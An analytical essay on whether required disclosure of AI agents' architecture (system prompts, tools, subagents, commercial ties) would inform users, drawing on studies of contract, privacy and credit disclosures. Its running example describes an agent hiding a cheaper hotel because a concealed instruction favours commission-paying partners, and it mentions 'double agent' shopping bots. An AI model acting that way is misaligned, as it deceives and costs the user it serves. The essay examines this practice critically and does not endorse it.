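# Will mandated transparency about the architecture of AI agents inform users?

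## What an AI agent is made of and what would be disclosed

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, taking actions such as searching, making purchases or editing files. Unlike a chatbot that answers questions about hotels, an agent can book one. Companies now offer agents for shopping, customer service, programming and office work. Because agents spend people's money and handle their personal data, lawmakers and advocates want companies to reveal more about how they work.

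Mandated disclosure has a long history outside AI. It legally requires one party to give another information, usually before the other makes a choice. For example, lenders have to state interest rates, and restaurant chains in some places have to post calorie counts. Whether similar requirements would inform users of AI agents depends partly on what an agent contains.

### The parts of an agent

An AI agent's architecture is its parts and the way they connect. In a hypothetical example, a booking company offers a software agent that arranges travel, and a user types a request for a flight to Lisbon and three nights in a hotel, to be booked today for at most €900.

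The *model* is usually a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. It is used to work out what the user wants and what to do next. It can't book anything on its own. Ordinary software around it, known as scaffolding, passes text in and out of the model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output.

The *system prompt* is text that the developer or deployer writes. The model receives it before the user's request and gives it priority over that request. The travel agent's system prompt might run to several pages, with instructions to be polite, quote prices with tax, and ask before booking a non-refundable room. One line reads "when several hotels fit the request, put partner hotels first". Partner hotels pay the booking company a commission. This line is a hidden instruction, meaning one that shapes the agent's behaviour but that the user can't see.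 Many hidden instructions are harmless, such as the one to be polite.

*Tools* are functions that the agent can call to get information or to act. The travel agent has a search tool and a payment tool. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates tools that only read information from tools that can change something. A bad payment costs the user money, which is worse than the few seconds wasted by a bad search.

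A *subagent* is an agent that the main agent starts and gives part of the task. The travel agent starts two, one for hotels and one for flights. Each has its own instructions, and either might run on a different model or belong to a different company. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) of four UK regulators, describes a very similar case. In it, a supervisor agent waits for the accommodation agents to finish before it hands work to the flight agents.

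*Memory* is what the agent stores between steps or trips, such as the user's preference for aisle seats. *Permissions* limit what each part may access or do. Here the hotel subagent may search but not pay. The main agent may pay up to €900 after an approval prompt, which is a request that the user allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it.

The hotel subagent finds two rooms that fit the request, one at €380 and one at a partner hotel for €410. The main agent follows its hidden instruction and proposes the partner hotel. An approval prompt shows the hotel's name, the dates and the price, and the user taps "allow". Everything on the screen is true, but the user never sees the €380 room or why the agent left it out.

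The preference for partner hotels could be somewhere other than the system prompt. The main agent could include it in the instructions it writes for the hotel subagent, or the company's hotel database could sort partners to the top before any model receives the results. In the second case, the company could publish the whole system prompt without revealing the preference. The bias could also come from outside the company. Respondents to the DRCF's consultation worried about agents that serve undisclosed partnerships and about shopping websites that sellers design to appeal to agents. A booking company might not know that such websites were influencing its agent.

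### What companies would disclose

Disclosures about agents that are in force, proposed or already in practice fall into five kinds:

- Companies tell people that they are dealing with an AI, as Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires.
- Companies publish the system prompt, which some developers do voluntarily and which a US federal procurement memo touches on for models that agencies buy.
- Companies describe the agent's tools and subagents, or at least, as IMDA recommends, the range of actions it can take and the data it can reach.
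- Companies reveal their commercial interests: the US House of Representatives' *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026), still a bill, would cover sponsored content in an AI tool's responses, and in the AI AGENT Act Senator Mark Warner (2026) proposes that agents act transparently in the user's best interest.
- Companies write technical documentation for experts and regulators, and the AI Agent Index tracks how much of it the developers of agents make public.

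No law in force in the EU, the UK or the US appears to require companies to tell consumers which tools an agent can call or which subagents it starts, although several rules come close to requiring this.

The UK Competition and Markets Authority's guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), covers when a business should tell customers that they are dealing with AI. It also calls for a deal-comparison service to disclose how much of the market it looked at, how it ranks results and any links with suppliers. These disclosures would cover the travel agent's preference for partner hotels but not the existence of a hotel subagent, since the guidance doesn't mention tools or subagents.

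Data protection law addresses the architecture indirectly. The GDPR requires organisations to tell people at least the categories of other organisations with which they intend to share personal data, according to Pinsent Masons' *Agentic AI raises transparency questions for retailers*. So if another company runs the flight subagent and receives the traveller's name, the privacy notice has to cover that company, perhaps under a category such as "travel service providers". If the booking company runs the same subagent on its own servers, this duty doesn't arise. Because the duty depends on who receives the data, two agents with identical parts could have quite different notices.

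California's AI Transparency Act is mostly irrelevant here. It concerns identifying AI-generated content, and the amendments enacted on 30 September 2026 keep that focus (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026). Singapore's framework has the most direct advice on agents, but it is only guidance. The May 2026 version, which is also guidance, added best practices on multi-agent systems and third-party agents (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

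The closest thing to a future duty is the Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026. Parliament and Council have yet to take positions on it, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) emphasises. The Act would set the first EU rules for automated systems that conclude contracts for consumers. According to Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, users would have to choose at first use whether to confirm every contract, confirm only certain ones (such as those above a chosen price) or let the agent conclude contracts alone. Before asking for consent, the agent would have to show basic information, including the price and the trader's identity. A separate rule covers commercial ties, and the information duty aims to stop shopping agents from becoming "double agents", which appear to serve the user while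 serving someone else. Dolejš reports no duty to list the agent's tools or subagents.

### Reasons for disclosure

Some of the arguments for these rules hold only if users read what companies disclose. The most familiar is that disclosure helps users make better choices. A user who knows about the partner hotels can ask for the cheapest room or switch to another agent. The DRCF writes that disclosures "might help empower consumers" when undisclosed partnerships shape an agent.

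Another such reason is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the agent actually is. A user with calibrated trust checks the dates on a booking only if the agent often gets dates wrong. *ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a design framework from Meta's research lab, proposes that an agent "should expose its inputs, reasoning, plans and past actions" in enough depth to inform oversight and build trust. It also acknowledges a possible trade-off, since a better-performing architecture might be harder to see into.

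"Build trust" is a slightly odd goal here, though the CMA and IMDA use similar language. An honest notice about the travel agent's hidden line should make users trust it less, at least on hotels. The DRCF worries that the conversational design of assistants leads people to trust them too much. If that's right, some good disclosures will hurt business, and companies will have little reason to make them prominent.

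There are other reasons to require disclosure even if hardly any users read it. One is deterrence, since a company that has to publish its preference for partner hotels may drop it. Another is auditing. When an agent books the wrong dates, someone has to work out whether the main agent, the flight subagent or an airline's website caused the mistake, which the DRCF notes is hard when errors cascade from one agent to the next. Logs and documentation let a regulator or a court trace the fault, and the traveller can get a refund without reading them. The DRCF also imagines "transparency agents", software that would monitor transactions between other agents and keep an audit trail.

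Another argument for disclosure is that people have a right to know about the software that acts in their name. A company would owe them that account whether or not they ever looked at it, so low reading rates don't weaken the argument. But the argument gives no reason to expect that anyone will be better informed, so a lawmaker who relies on it shouldn't also present the rule as a way of informing consumers.

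### The five steps

For a disclosure to help a user directly, the user must notice it, read it, understand it, be able to act on it, and then act on it. The travel agent's disclosure could fail at any of these steps. It might sit in a settings menu that nobody opens while booking, or run to nine screens. A sentence like "selected properties may receive priority" might leave a careful reader unsure whether tonight's hotel costs more because of it. A reader who understands the disclosure still needs a way to act on it, such as a switch that turns the preference off or a rival agent that has no such preference. Some people who have a switch will leave it alone because they want to finish booking their trip.

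Each step passes on only a share of the people who reached it, so the shares multiply:

users helped = all users × share who notice × share of those who read × share of those who understand × share of those who can act × share of those who do

Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of 1,000 users open the notice (100 users), 30% of those understand it (30), and 20% of those can act on it (6). For simplicity, opening the notice here includes both noticing and reading it. The notice would help 6 users in 1,000 if everyone who could act did so, and 3 if only half did.

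None of the individual shares looks disastrous, but their product is 0.6%, or 6 users in 1,000. It is also hard to raise. If the company rewrote the notice so well that every reader understood it, the number of users helped would rise from 6 to 20, and the notice would still do nothing for the other 980. The final share can never exceed the smallest share in the chain, so while only 10% of users open the notice, it can help at most 100 in 1,000, however good the rest of the design is.

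Each share in this calculation has to describe the people who completed the previous step. People who open notices are probably more careful than average, so multiplying figures from surveys of the general public could understate a disclosure's benefit. And 0.6% of ten million users is still 60,000 people, which might justify a notice that costs little to produce. But readers' time counts too. If the 100 people who open the notice spend two minutes each, they spend about 33 minutes in total for each person it helps. That much reading is worthwhile when the notice concerns a serious medical or financial risk, but not when it concerns a €30 difference in room price.

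Agents make it harder for users to notice and read disclosures. The DRCF points out that an agent may compare offers, accept terms and pay almost simultaneously, which leaves the user little time to notice them. Approval prompts slow the agent down and show the user information, but they also cause what the regulators call "consent fatigue", in which people tire of reading the requests and start to agree automatically.

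Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, argues that a retailer can't just give a shopper's agent the information required by consumer law. Someone must read and understand it when the contract forms, he says, which suggests that it has to reach the consumer. If he is right, the law requires a person to read the information even when the user has delegated that reading to an agent.

### When companies change instead

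Disclosure can also help people who never see it. Suppose a new rule obliges the booking company to state that its agent favours partner hotels. Before publishing the statement, managers have to consider how it would look in a newspaper. They may decide that the commission isn't worth the bad publicity and delete that instruction from the system prompt. Every user then gets the €380 room as the first suggestion, including the 900 in 1,000 who would never have opened the notice. This is a company response, meaning a change that the discloser makes because it must disclose, whether or not users read anything.

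If the company drops the preference, every user benefits, so the number helped doesn't shrink at each step as it does with the notice. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that the rule has a 1 in 100 chance of making the company do this. On average, that would help 10 users in 1,000, compared with 6 from the notice, though there is a 99 in 100 chance that this route helps nobody. A disclosure that almost no user reads could therefore still be worth having if it gives companies some reason to change.

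That reason usually depends on an intermediary who reads the disclosure for users, such as a journalist, auditor, researcher, regulator or software program. One reporter who compares the published system prompts of six travel agents could worry their owners more than thousands of ordinary readers could. The threat of a penalty also helps. The CMA reminds businesses that they can be fined up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking UK consumer protection law. A company that publishes "we rank hotels by price" while keeping the partner line gives the regulator a statement to check against its conduct.

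Companies can respond in less useful ways. The booking company could keep the preference but describe it vaguely. If the rule covers only system prompts, it could move the preference into the search tool's ranking and publish a prompt that doesn't mention it. Users would be no better off, and an intermediary who trusted the prompt would be worse informed than before.

A survey of who read and understood a notice will not show that a company dropped a bad practice the week before publication. If hotel rankings improve after a rule takes effect, that is not evidence that any user understood the notice. The rule may not have caused the improvement either, since a rival's lower prices or a newspaper story could also explain it. To separate these possibilities, researchers need to know what users read, what companies did before the rule, and what similar companies not covered by the rule did at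 the same time.

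## Contract terms and privacy policies

People who buy software or join a social network usually agree to a contract and a privacy policy, which they can read first. Researchers have counted how many people read them. These counts are relevant to AI agents because a published system prompt would also be long, technical and one click away from what the user came to do.

### The case against mandated disclosure

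The best-known attack on such documents is Ben-Shahar and Schneider's *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010). They searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois, found several hundred that require disclosures, and then surveyed the research on whether disclosures help. They concluded that mandated disclosure "chronically fails to accomplish its purpose". They accept that information can help people decide, but they object to lawmakers choosing a standard set of facts in advance for everyone.

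They think mandated disclosure is bound to fail because too many people have to do too many things right. Lawmakers have to pick the right facts. Companies have to interpret the rule, collect the data and present it clearly, even when clarity costs them sales. The user's part then begins with noticing and reading the disclosure. This chain is longer than the five steps in the travel example, and the losses compound in the same way.

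Much of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's evidence concerns whether people understand what is disclosed to them. US financial companies write privacy notices at the reading level of a third- or fourth-year college student. Even good readers may lack the background to interpret what they read. In one study, people choosing a health plan took a high rate of hospitalisation for pneumonia as a sign that the plan approved hospital care generously, when it actually indicated a failure to vaccinate. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that plainer drafting can fix this. A writer who avoids a technical term has to explain everything it covers, which makes the document longer.

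*More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) describes two problems with disclosure: overload, when one document contains too much information, and accumulation, when people face so many disclosures that they couldn't read them all even if each were excellent. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau designed a better mortgage form, which scored well in its tests. But borrowers get at least 50 forms when they sign for a mortgage, often more than a hundred pages, and no single agency can reduce the number. Reading every privacy policy one agrees to in a year would take 180 to 300 hours, or between four and eight working weeks, according to an estimate cited in *Cognitive Economic Curves* (Bucher, Caplin and colleagues, 2025). Ben-Shahar compares attention to a shared pasture, because each lawmaker who adds a disclosure uses up some of it and has no reason to consider the effect on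 the others.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider deliberately offer little in place of disclosure, because they doubt that any one technique could do all the jobs lawmakers have given it and want solutions fitted to each problem. Ben-Shahar adds that little is lost by abandoning something that doesn't work. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, an essay for The Regulatory Review, the two also argue that intermediaries are a substitute for mandated disclosure and don't need it to do their work.

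### How many people open the terms

People overstate in surveys how much they read contracts, so *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) used browsing records instead. The records came from a representative panel of US households who let a research company log every web page they visited and how long they stayed. The study followed 45,091 of these households in January 2007 as they visited the websites of 66 companies that sold software or gave it away online. All 66 companies published their licence agreement, the contract that governs use of the software, but didn't make customers click through it before buying.

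Some visitors to a seller's site only want a manual or a software update, so the researchers tried several definitions of a shopper. Among people who looked at five or more pages of a seller's site in the month, about 0.12% opened the licence. Among those who started to pay, 6 out of 3,534 did, or 0.17%. In the published version of the study, which covered 90 companies, Bakos and colleagues (2014) also found one or two readers per 1,000 shoppers.

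Even these figures overstate how many people read the licence, because anyone who spent at least one second on the licence page counted as a reader. The average licence had 2,277 words and would take about nine minutes to read. The median visit lasted 29 seconds, which is enough time to read about 120 words, or one-twentieth of the licence.

The data are old and come from one market, where the stakes were usually low. Other studies have found higher rates. A technical report by the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that ran experiments on this for the UK government, gives estimates from under 1% to roughly 20% for the rate of opening terms or privacy policies. Some of these estimates rely on what people say they do.

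A sign-up page can also show everyone the terms. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. The students could open the privacy policy or skip it, and then they all saw the terms of service. One clause, quoted in Sovern's *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network*, made users "immediately assign their first-born child" to the company. Another allowed NameDrop to share data with the US National Security Agency. The researchers found that 98% of the students missed these clauses.

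Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022), in *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 or over, a group that reports strong concern about privacy. This time the terms required members to give up a kidney or another "redundant organ".

| | 543 students | 500 adults aged 50 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed to the privacy policy without opening it | 74% | 77.6% |
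| Average time on the privacy policy, for those who opened it | 76 seconds | about 70 seconds |
| Average time on the terms of service | 51 seconds | 81 seconds |
| Time needed to read the terms | about 16 minutes | 16 to 27 minutes |
| Accepted the terms | 93% | 83.4% |

The older group was no more likely to open the policy, although 65% of Americans over 50 had said in a separate survey that they read privacy policies.

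The planted clauses about giving up a child or a kidney had no real consequences, and participants thought they were reviewing a website before its launch, with an account they could delete afterwards. They had less reason to read the terms than a real customer would. Acceptance is also a rough measure of whether people read the terms. Seven per cent of the students refused them but only 2% noticed the planted clauses, so most of the refusals must have had some other cause.

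According to the table, putting the terms on everybody's screen got people to look at them for about a minute. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch also describe an earlier experiment in which participants spent close to a minute on a 451-word privacy statement. If people give a document about a minute whatever its length, they could read more than half of the short statement but only about 5% of NameDrop's 4,741 words of terms. The comparison is between different studies with different people, so it's only suggestive, but it gives a reason to keep notices short.

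Most sign-up pages also encourage users to skip the policy, by giving them a prominent button to agree and only a small link to the text. Obar argues that service providers therefore share the blame when users don't read it.

### Whether better drafting is the cure

Clearer notices should help if length and jargon put readers off. Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested this with a survey about risky sexual behaviour, a subject on which people might care who sees their answers. The survey's stated purpose was to support the development of treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. In the first round, according to University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, a control group saw a blank screen and every other respondent saw one of six versions of the same privacy policy. The versions ranged from one that followed every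 recommended practice (clear headings, concrete examples, active language, readable type) to one that followed none.

The privacy policy's terms were alarming, and the clearest version stated that the researchers would sell respondents' data and give it to insurers. Yet the policy's format had no detectable effect on what respondents understood about their rights or how much they revealed about their sex lives. Chilton said respondents were "very pleased with our policy", as was the group that had seen a blank screen.

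The researchers also tested warning boxes that listed only the practices people would least expect. According to the working paper, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016), none of the techniques informed respondents or changed their behaviour. The published abstract makes the slightly weaker claim that they had "little or no effect". Because Ben-Shahar had already written that privacy disclosures were useless, he and his co-author circulated their draft before collecting the data, which makes it harder to suspect that they shaped the analysis to fit his view.

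Still, Ben-Shahar has concluded more from the experiment than it can support. In testimony to Congress, he said his research showed that simplified disclosures would not change the behaviour of consumers or of the companies that collect their data (Ben-Shahar, 2017). But the experiment measured only consumers, so it couldn't have detected a company that dropped a practice to avoid listing it in a warning box.

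Nor does the result show that drafting never matters. Bucher and colleagues, some of them economists at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), found that it does when people have a reason to concentrate. Participants in their experiments read privacy disclosures and decided whether to accept each policy. The researchers had fixed in advance which policies were good. Accepting a good one earned the participant a sum of money, accepting a bad one lost the same sum, and rejecting either was worth nothing. If half the policies are good, then:

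average earnings = ½ × stake × (share of good policies accepted − share of bad policies accepted)

Suppose, for illustration, that the stake is $2 and someone accepts 80% of the good policies and 30% of the bad ones. They earn an average of 50 cents per decision, while someone who accepts everything without reading earns nothing on average. A clearer disclosure helps people tell good policies from bad, which widens the gap between the two acceptance rates. By varying the stake, the researchers could also estimate how much mental effort each version required.

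Short, focused disclosures substantially improved decisions. Irrelevant details mostly led people to reject good policies, while wordy language led them to accept bad ones.

These findings are compatible with Ben-Shahar and Chilton's. Bucher and colleagues paid participants for correct answers, which gave them a motive to read, and the wording affected how well they understood. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's respondents had no such motive. A traveller booking a hotel is probably more like those respondents, because they can't know that the partner-hotel line costs them €30 until they have read it.

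People who understand a disclosure also may not act on it. According to the law school, Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler showed 1,441 Americans vague or explicit descriptions of how Google analyses email and Facebook uses facial recognition. Participants seem to have read them closely. Many found the practices highly intrusive, but they thought they had agreed to them whichever version they saw.

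### Whether a few readers can protect everyone

Low reading rates would matter less if a few careful customers could secure good terms for everyone, as the informed-minority argument claims. A seller can't tell who reads the contract, so it offers everyone the same terms. If enough readers would refuse to buy on bad terms, the seller would lose more from the missed sales than it would save by imposing those terms on everyone, so non-readers get good terms too. Scholars have used the argument to oppose regulation, and a US appeals court relied on similar reasoning about competition when it enforced a software licence in 1996.

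How many readers are enough? Suppose a program sells for €50 to 1,000 customers and good terms, such as a year of free support, cost the seller €10 per customer. For simplicity, the program costs nothing else to supply. With good terms the seller makes 1,000 × €40 = €40,000. With bad terms it makes €50 from each customer who stays. Bad terms therefore pay unless more than 200 customers leave. More generally, if every reader walks away from bad terms and readers are otherwise as likely to buy as anyone else:

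share of readers needed = extra cost of good terms ÷ profit per sale on bad terms

In this example, that is €10 ÷ €50, or 20%. These proportions are realistic, since Bakos and colleagues estimated from what software companies charged for support that providing it cost about 20% of the product's price. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde, who first applied the argument to contracts, used examples in which a fifth to a third of customers had to be informed. The actual share of readers was 0.1% to 0.2%. At 0.2%, the seller in the example would offer good terms only if they cost less than 10 cents per customer.

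The argument also depends on readers acting on what they read, and they may not. In *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (2012), Marotta-Wurgler found that software shoppers who read the licence were just as likely to buy when its terms were bad. If that holds generally, the argument would fail however many people read the terms. She also found that displaying the licence more prominently barely increased reading.

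To see whether shoppers were learning about licences elsewhere, Bakos and colleagues checked visits to 25 websites that reviewed software or covered consumer complaints. In 148,552 shopping sessions, three people reached a page with information about licence terms. Two of them had downloaded a program that analyses licences for the user, an early example of software as an intermediary.

None of this proves that the terms were bad. A company may treat customers decently to protect its reputation. Earlier work on 647 software licences found that almost all were stricter than the law's default rules, but they didn't all offer only the legal minimum. Similarly, *Understanding Privacy Policies* found that the average privacy policy met only 39% of the guidelines that the FTC issued in 2012, and found no evidence that companies had updated their policies in response. But adult websites gave the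 clearest notices and reported collecting and sharing less data than other sites. Their customers have an obvious interest in privacy, and companies may know this even if nobody reads the policy.

Schwartz himself has moved away from relying on readers. In *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, he calls attempts to make consumers read ever-longer disclosures "quixotic" and proposes that companies find out what their customers expect the contract to contain. Terms at least as good as the typical customer expects would be binding even if buried in the contract, but worse terms would be binding only if the company put them in a standard warning box. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's results suggest that many people would ignore the box. The rule could still work, because a company unwilling to display an unfavorable term would have to drop it or lose the right to enforce it.

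### Objections to abandoning disclosure

Few of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's critics dispute that people don't read disclosures. Radin (2014), in *Dismissing Disclosure?*, finds that point hard to disagree with, but she objects that many disclosure rules exist because of what companies do when they are free to write their own fine print. Customers don't read the fine print either, and companies exploit that. If lawmakers only repeal the disclosure rules, customers still face the company's contract, with less official help.

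An essay in The Regulatory Review treats useless disclosure as a symptom of weak regulation. On this view, the harm comes from the legal effect of the fine print, which lets a company take away a customer's right to sue, for instance, with a clause on page nine. The remedy would be to stop such terms from binding anyone. This is a good objection to simply abolishing disclosure, but it is not evidence that disclosure informs people.

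The same essay maintains that people do want disclosures, "perhaps especially those disclosures they do not read". The availability of a document reassures them that the company has nothing to hide, or that savvier customers would already have driven out a bad product. Shoppers who think this way are relying on the informed-minority argument, and evidence from software licences indicates that the reassurance is mostly false, so a disclosure people value can leave them less protected.

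In *TMI?*, Bubb (2015) accepts most of the case against long documents but rejects a general presumption against disclosure. He would judge each rule on its own evidence, and some rules have done well. Before the US made nutrition labels compulsory, low-fat salad dressings typically carried them and high-fat dressings didn't. Once every dressing had to have a label, sales of the fattiest ones fell significantly. The fat content on a bottle is far easier to use than a licence agreement, and shoppers see it while choosing.

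Bubb also notes that a disclosure can change behaviour without informing people. One study estimated that graphic warnings on cigarette packets cut smoking in Canada by 12% to 20%. But in US survey data that Bubb analysed, only 41.5% of smokers underestimated the risk of dying from smoking. A picture that frightens everyone into a higher estimate would make the other 58.5% less accurate. The warnings may well be worth having for the lives they save, but a fall in smoking isn't evidence that smokers know the risks better.

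### A long public document about an agent

Suppose the booking company from the earlier example publishes its travel agent's whole system prompt behind a link on the booking page. If its customers behave like software shoppers, one or two in 1,000 will open it, and half of those will leave within 30 seconds. The earlier assumption that 10% would open the notice now looks very optimistic. If 0.2% open it and the other invented shares stay the same (30% understand, 20% can act), the prompt would help at most about one customer in 8,000.

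Customers wouldn't discipline the company either. If commission from partner hotels raised its profit per booking from €30 to €40, dropping the line about them from the prompt would pay off only if more than a quarter of customers would otherwise read it and leave. If everyone had to scroll through the prompt, they would probably pay attention for about a minute and then tap "agree". A one-sentence notice about partner hotels next to the price is more likely to work, although Ben-Shahar and Chilton's results with warning boxes are a reason not to expect too much of it.

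A short notice can't replace the full text for every purpose. Hintze's *In Defense of the Long Privacy Statement* argues that none of the proposed short formats has been a satisfactory substitute for a detailed account of what an organisation does with data. An auditor investigating why the agent skipped the €380 room would need the whole prompt and probably the search tool's ranking rules.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider claim that intermediaries can manage without mandated disclosure. This is plausible for contracts, because a company that wants to enforce its terms generally has to make them available to customers, and journalists can read them too. The claim is the weakest part of their case when applied to agents, because a company's instructions to an agent work even if nobody outside the company sees them. The reading studies don't settle whether publishing those instructions would help,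 because they counted shoppers, and the people most likely to read a system prompt closely are reporters, researchers and competitors.

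## Credit card and loan disclosures

Credit is a good subject for comparing disclosure of a costly practice with restrictions on it, because lawmakers have tried both and banks record every fee and payment. Researchers can therefore measure what borrowers did after a disclosure as well as whether they read it.

### One law with two kinds of rule

The US Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure Act of 2009, or CARD Act, limited fees and required a new notice on monthly bills. From February 2010, a bank could charge a customer for exceeding their credit limit only if the customer had explicitly agreed to such fees. From August 2010, it generally couldn't charge more than $25 for a late payment, or $35 if one of the customer's previous six payments was also late. The notice, which banks had to print from February 2010, showed how long the debt would take to clear and the total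 cost if the customer paid only the minimum each month. It also showed the monthly payment that would clear the debt in 36 months.

The Act took effect soon after the financial crisis, when borrowing was changing anyway. To separate the law's effects from the crisis, Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, compared consumer cards with small business cards, which the Act didn't cover. Banks issue both through the same departments and check the applicant's personal credit score for both, and fees on the two had moved in parallel before the Act. If nothing else affected them differently, then:

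effect of the law = change on consumer cards − change on business cards

The records covered 160 million accounts at the eight largest US banks. The researchers could measure the effects of the Act's two parts separately, because any effect of the limits would show up in the fees that banks collected, and any effect of the notice would show up in the number of people paying the 36-month amount.

The fee limits cut borrowing costs by 1.6% of balances a year. Americans owed $744 billion on credit cards in early 2010, so the savings come to about $11.9 billion a year. Borrowers with low credit scores saved about $58 per account, compared with about $8 for everyone else.

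The notice saved customers much less than the fee limits did. The share of accounts paying roughly the 36-month amount rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%. Agarwal and colleagues couldn't tell whether these customers would otherwise have paid more or less, so they calculated the maximum savings. If they all would otherwise have paid nothing, each saved $24 a year in interest, for a national total of $57 million. Even on that assumption, the fee limits saved about 200 times as much.

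Many banks put the new information only in the monthly statement, which online customers had to open as a PDF, so many people probably never saw it. The comparison therefore shows how well the notice worked as banks delivered it, and a better design might have done more.

The largest saving for low-score borrowers came from the consent rule. Their total fees fell by 5.3% of balances, and over-limit fees accounted for 3.3 points of that. Banks mostly kept approving purchases that took customers over their limits but stopped charging the fee. Under the consent rule, even a customer who ignores every letter from the bank pays no over-limit fee, whereas a notice about the fees would have helped only customers who completed all five steps from noticing to acting.

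Critics of the Act had predicted that banks would recover the lost fees through higher interest. Agarwal and colleagues' best estimate was that banks recovered nothing, although the data can't rule out a recovery of up to 61%. Their explanation is that borrowers tend to overlook fees. Suppose a bank loses $50 a year in fees from a customer and raises interest by $50. The total cost is unchanged, but a customer who looks only at the interest rate sees a more expensive card and may leave. The bank therefore does better to absorb the loss, provided it was making enough profit to do so. The study's data end in December 2011, too early to show whether banks later introduced new fees.

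### Large print in Mexico

The CARD Act notice might have failed because it was easy to miss. *Are Information Disclosures Effective?* (Seira, Elizondo and Laguna-Müggenburg, 2017) tested messages that were much harder to miss. Jotwell, a website where legal scholars review recent work, described the trial as a test of the short, psychologically informed disclosures that regulators now prefer to comprehensive ones.

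A large Mexican bank drew a sample of 167,190 cards from the riskiest third of its customers. Researchers grouped similar customers together and randomly selected 77,175 from within those groups. In February 2011 the bank sent each of them one of seven messages and sent nothing to the other 90,015. The envelope looked like a monthly statement but held only the message, with the important figures in roughly 50-point type.

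These customers knew little about their debt. Their cards charged 44% interest on average, and only 3% of those surveyed said they knew their exact rate. In a later survey, customers thought they would need 13 months to pay off their debt, but the average was 27 months of minimum payments, according to the bank's data.

| Message | Customers | Change in average debt, March | Change in share behind on payments, March |
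|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's interest rate | 12,900 | −35 pesos | none |
| Months needed to clear the debt | 12,825 | +43 pesos | none |
| Debt above that of similar people | 12,825 | −104 pesos | −0.2 points |
| The same, with advice | 12,825 | −29 pesos | +0.2 points |
| Warning that people overestimate their ability to repay | 12,900 | −126 pesos | −0.2 points |
| High risk of default compared with similar people | 6,444 | −233 pesos | −1.5 points |
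| Low risk of default compared with similar people | 6,456 | +4 pesos | +1.4 points |

Customers owed about 17,400 pesos on average, so even the largest fall in debt was little more than 1%. Of all customers, 18.3% were behind on their payments. Only four changes in the table stand out clearly from chance: the falls in debt after the overconfidence warning and the high-risk message, and the changes in late payment after the two risk messages. No effect lasted more than two months.

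Lending disclosures normally state the interest rate, but showing it in enormous type changed neither debt nor late payment. Showing customers how many months they would need to clear their debt, which also appears in the CARD Act notice, didn't reduce debt either. Among customers with large debts, it made late payment slightly more common in April, perhaps because the figure discouraged them.

The high-risk message worked best, cutting late payment by about 8%. It showed a thermometer with an arrow at the hot end and contained hardly any precise information, so it may have alarmed people more than it informed them, much like graphic warnings on cigarette packets. The low-risk message congratulated customers on their behaviour, and more of them then fell behind on payments.

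One result suggests having an alternative matters. Among customers who also had a card from another bank, the interest-rate message cut debt by 525 pesos, or about 3%. These customers could move their borrowing elsewhere, the fourth of the five steps. But this was one of several subgroups the researchers examined, and a 3% fall is small.

Seira and colleagues also report a trial at two other banks, which sent customers a table of competitors' interest rates and annual fees. Each group had about 30,000 customers, and some received the table every month for seven months. The table had no detectable effect on debt or late payment, regardless of how often customers received it.

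The high-risk letter cost 2.5 pesos and raised the bank's profit by an estimated 285 pesos per customer, mostly because fewer people fell behind on payments. A bank therefore has a good reason to send that letter even if the law doesn't require it, but no such reason to send one that would persuade customers to borrow elsewhere.

### Payday loans priced in dollars

*Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing* (Bertrand and Morse, 2010) found a larger effect. A payday loan is a small advance due on the borrower's next payday, typically with a fee of $15 to $17 per $100 borrowed. US law already requires lenders to disclose the annual percentage rate (APR), which is usually above 400%.

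Borrowers see this figure and often don't take it in. When the researchers later telephoned 185 of them, about half said they didn't know the APR on a typical payday loan. Many of the others put it at around 15%, apparently confusing it with the fee per $100. Most of those who estimated the cost of borrowing $300 for three months gave the fee for a single pay period. Someone who is paid every two weeks and keeps renewing the loan actually pays:

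$45 per pay period × 6 pay periods = $270

The experiment took place in 2008 at 77 shops of a national chain, where clerks hand over the cash in an envelope. On randomly chosen days, the envelope carried one of three messages:

- The APR message put the payday rate of 443% beside typical rates for a credit card (16%), a car loan (18%) and a subprime mortgage (10%).
- The dollar message showed that $300 costs $45 for two weeks and $270 for three months, compared with $2.50 and $15 on a credit card.
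- The renewal message showed how many times borrowers typically renew a loan before repaying it.

Borrowers in the control group, who got the usual envelope, took out a loan in 54% of pay periods over roughly the next four months. The dollar message lowered this by 5.9 percentage points, or 11%. It also reduced the average amount borrowed per pay period by $55, compared with $38 for the APR message and $28 for the renewal message. A savings planner included in some envelopes made no difference.

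Unlike an ordinary interest-rate notice, the dollar message gave the cost in money, added up the fees over the months that people often keep these loans, and included a familiar product for comparison. Bertrand and Morse combined these features to make the message as powerful as possible, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. They also couldn't establish that the dollar message reduced how often people borrowed more than the other two messages did, although its effect was the most consistent.

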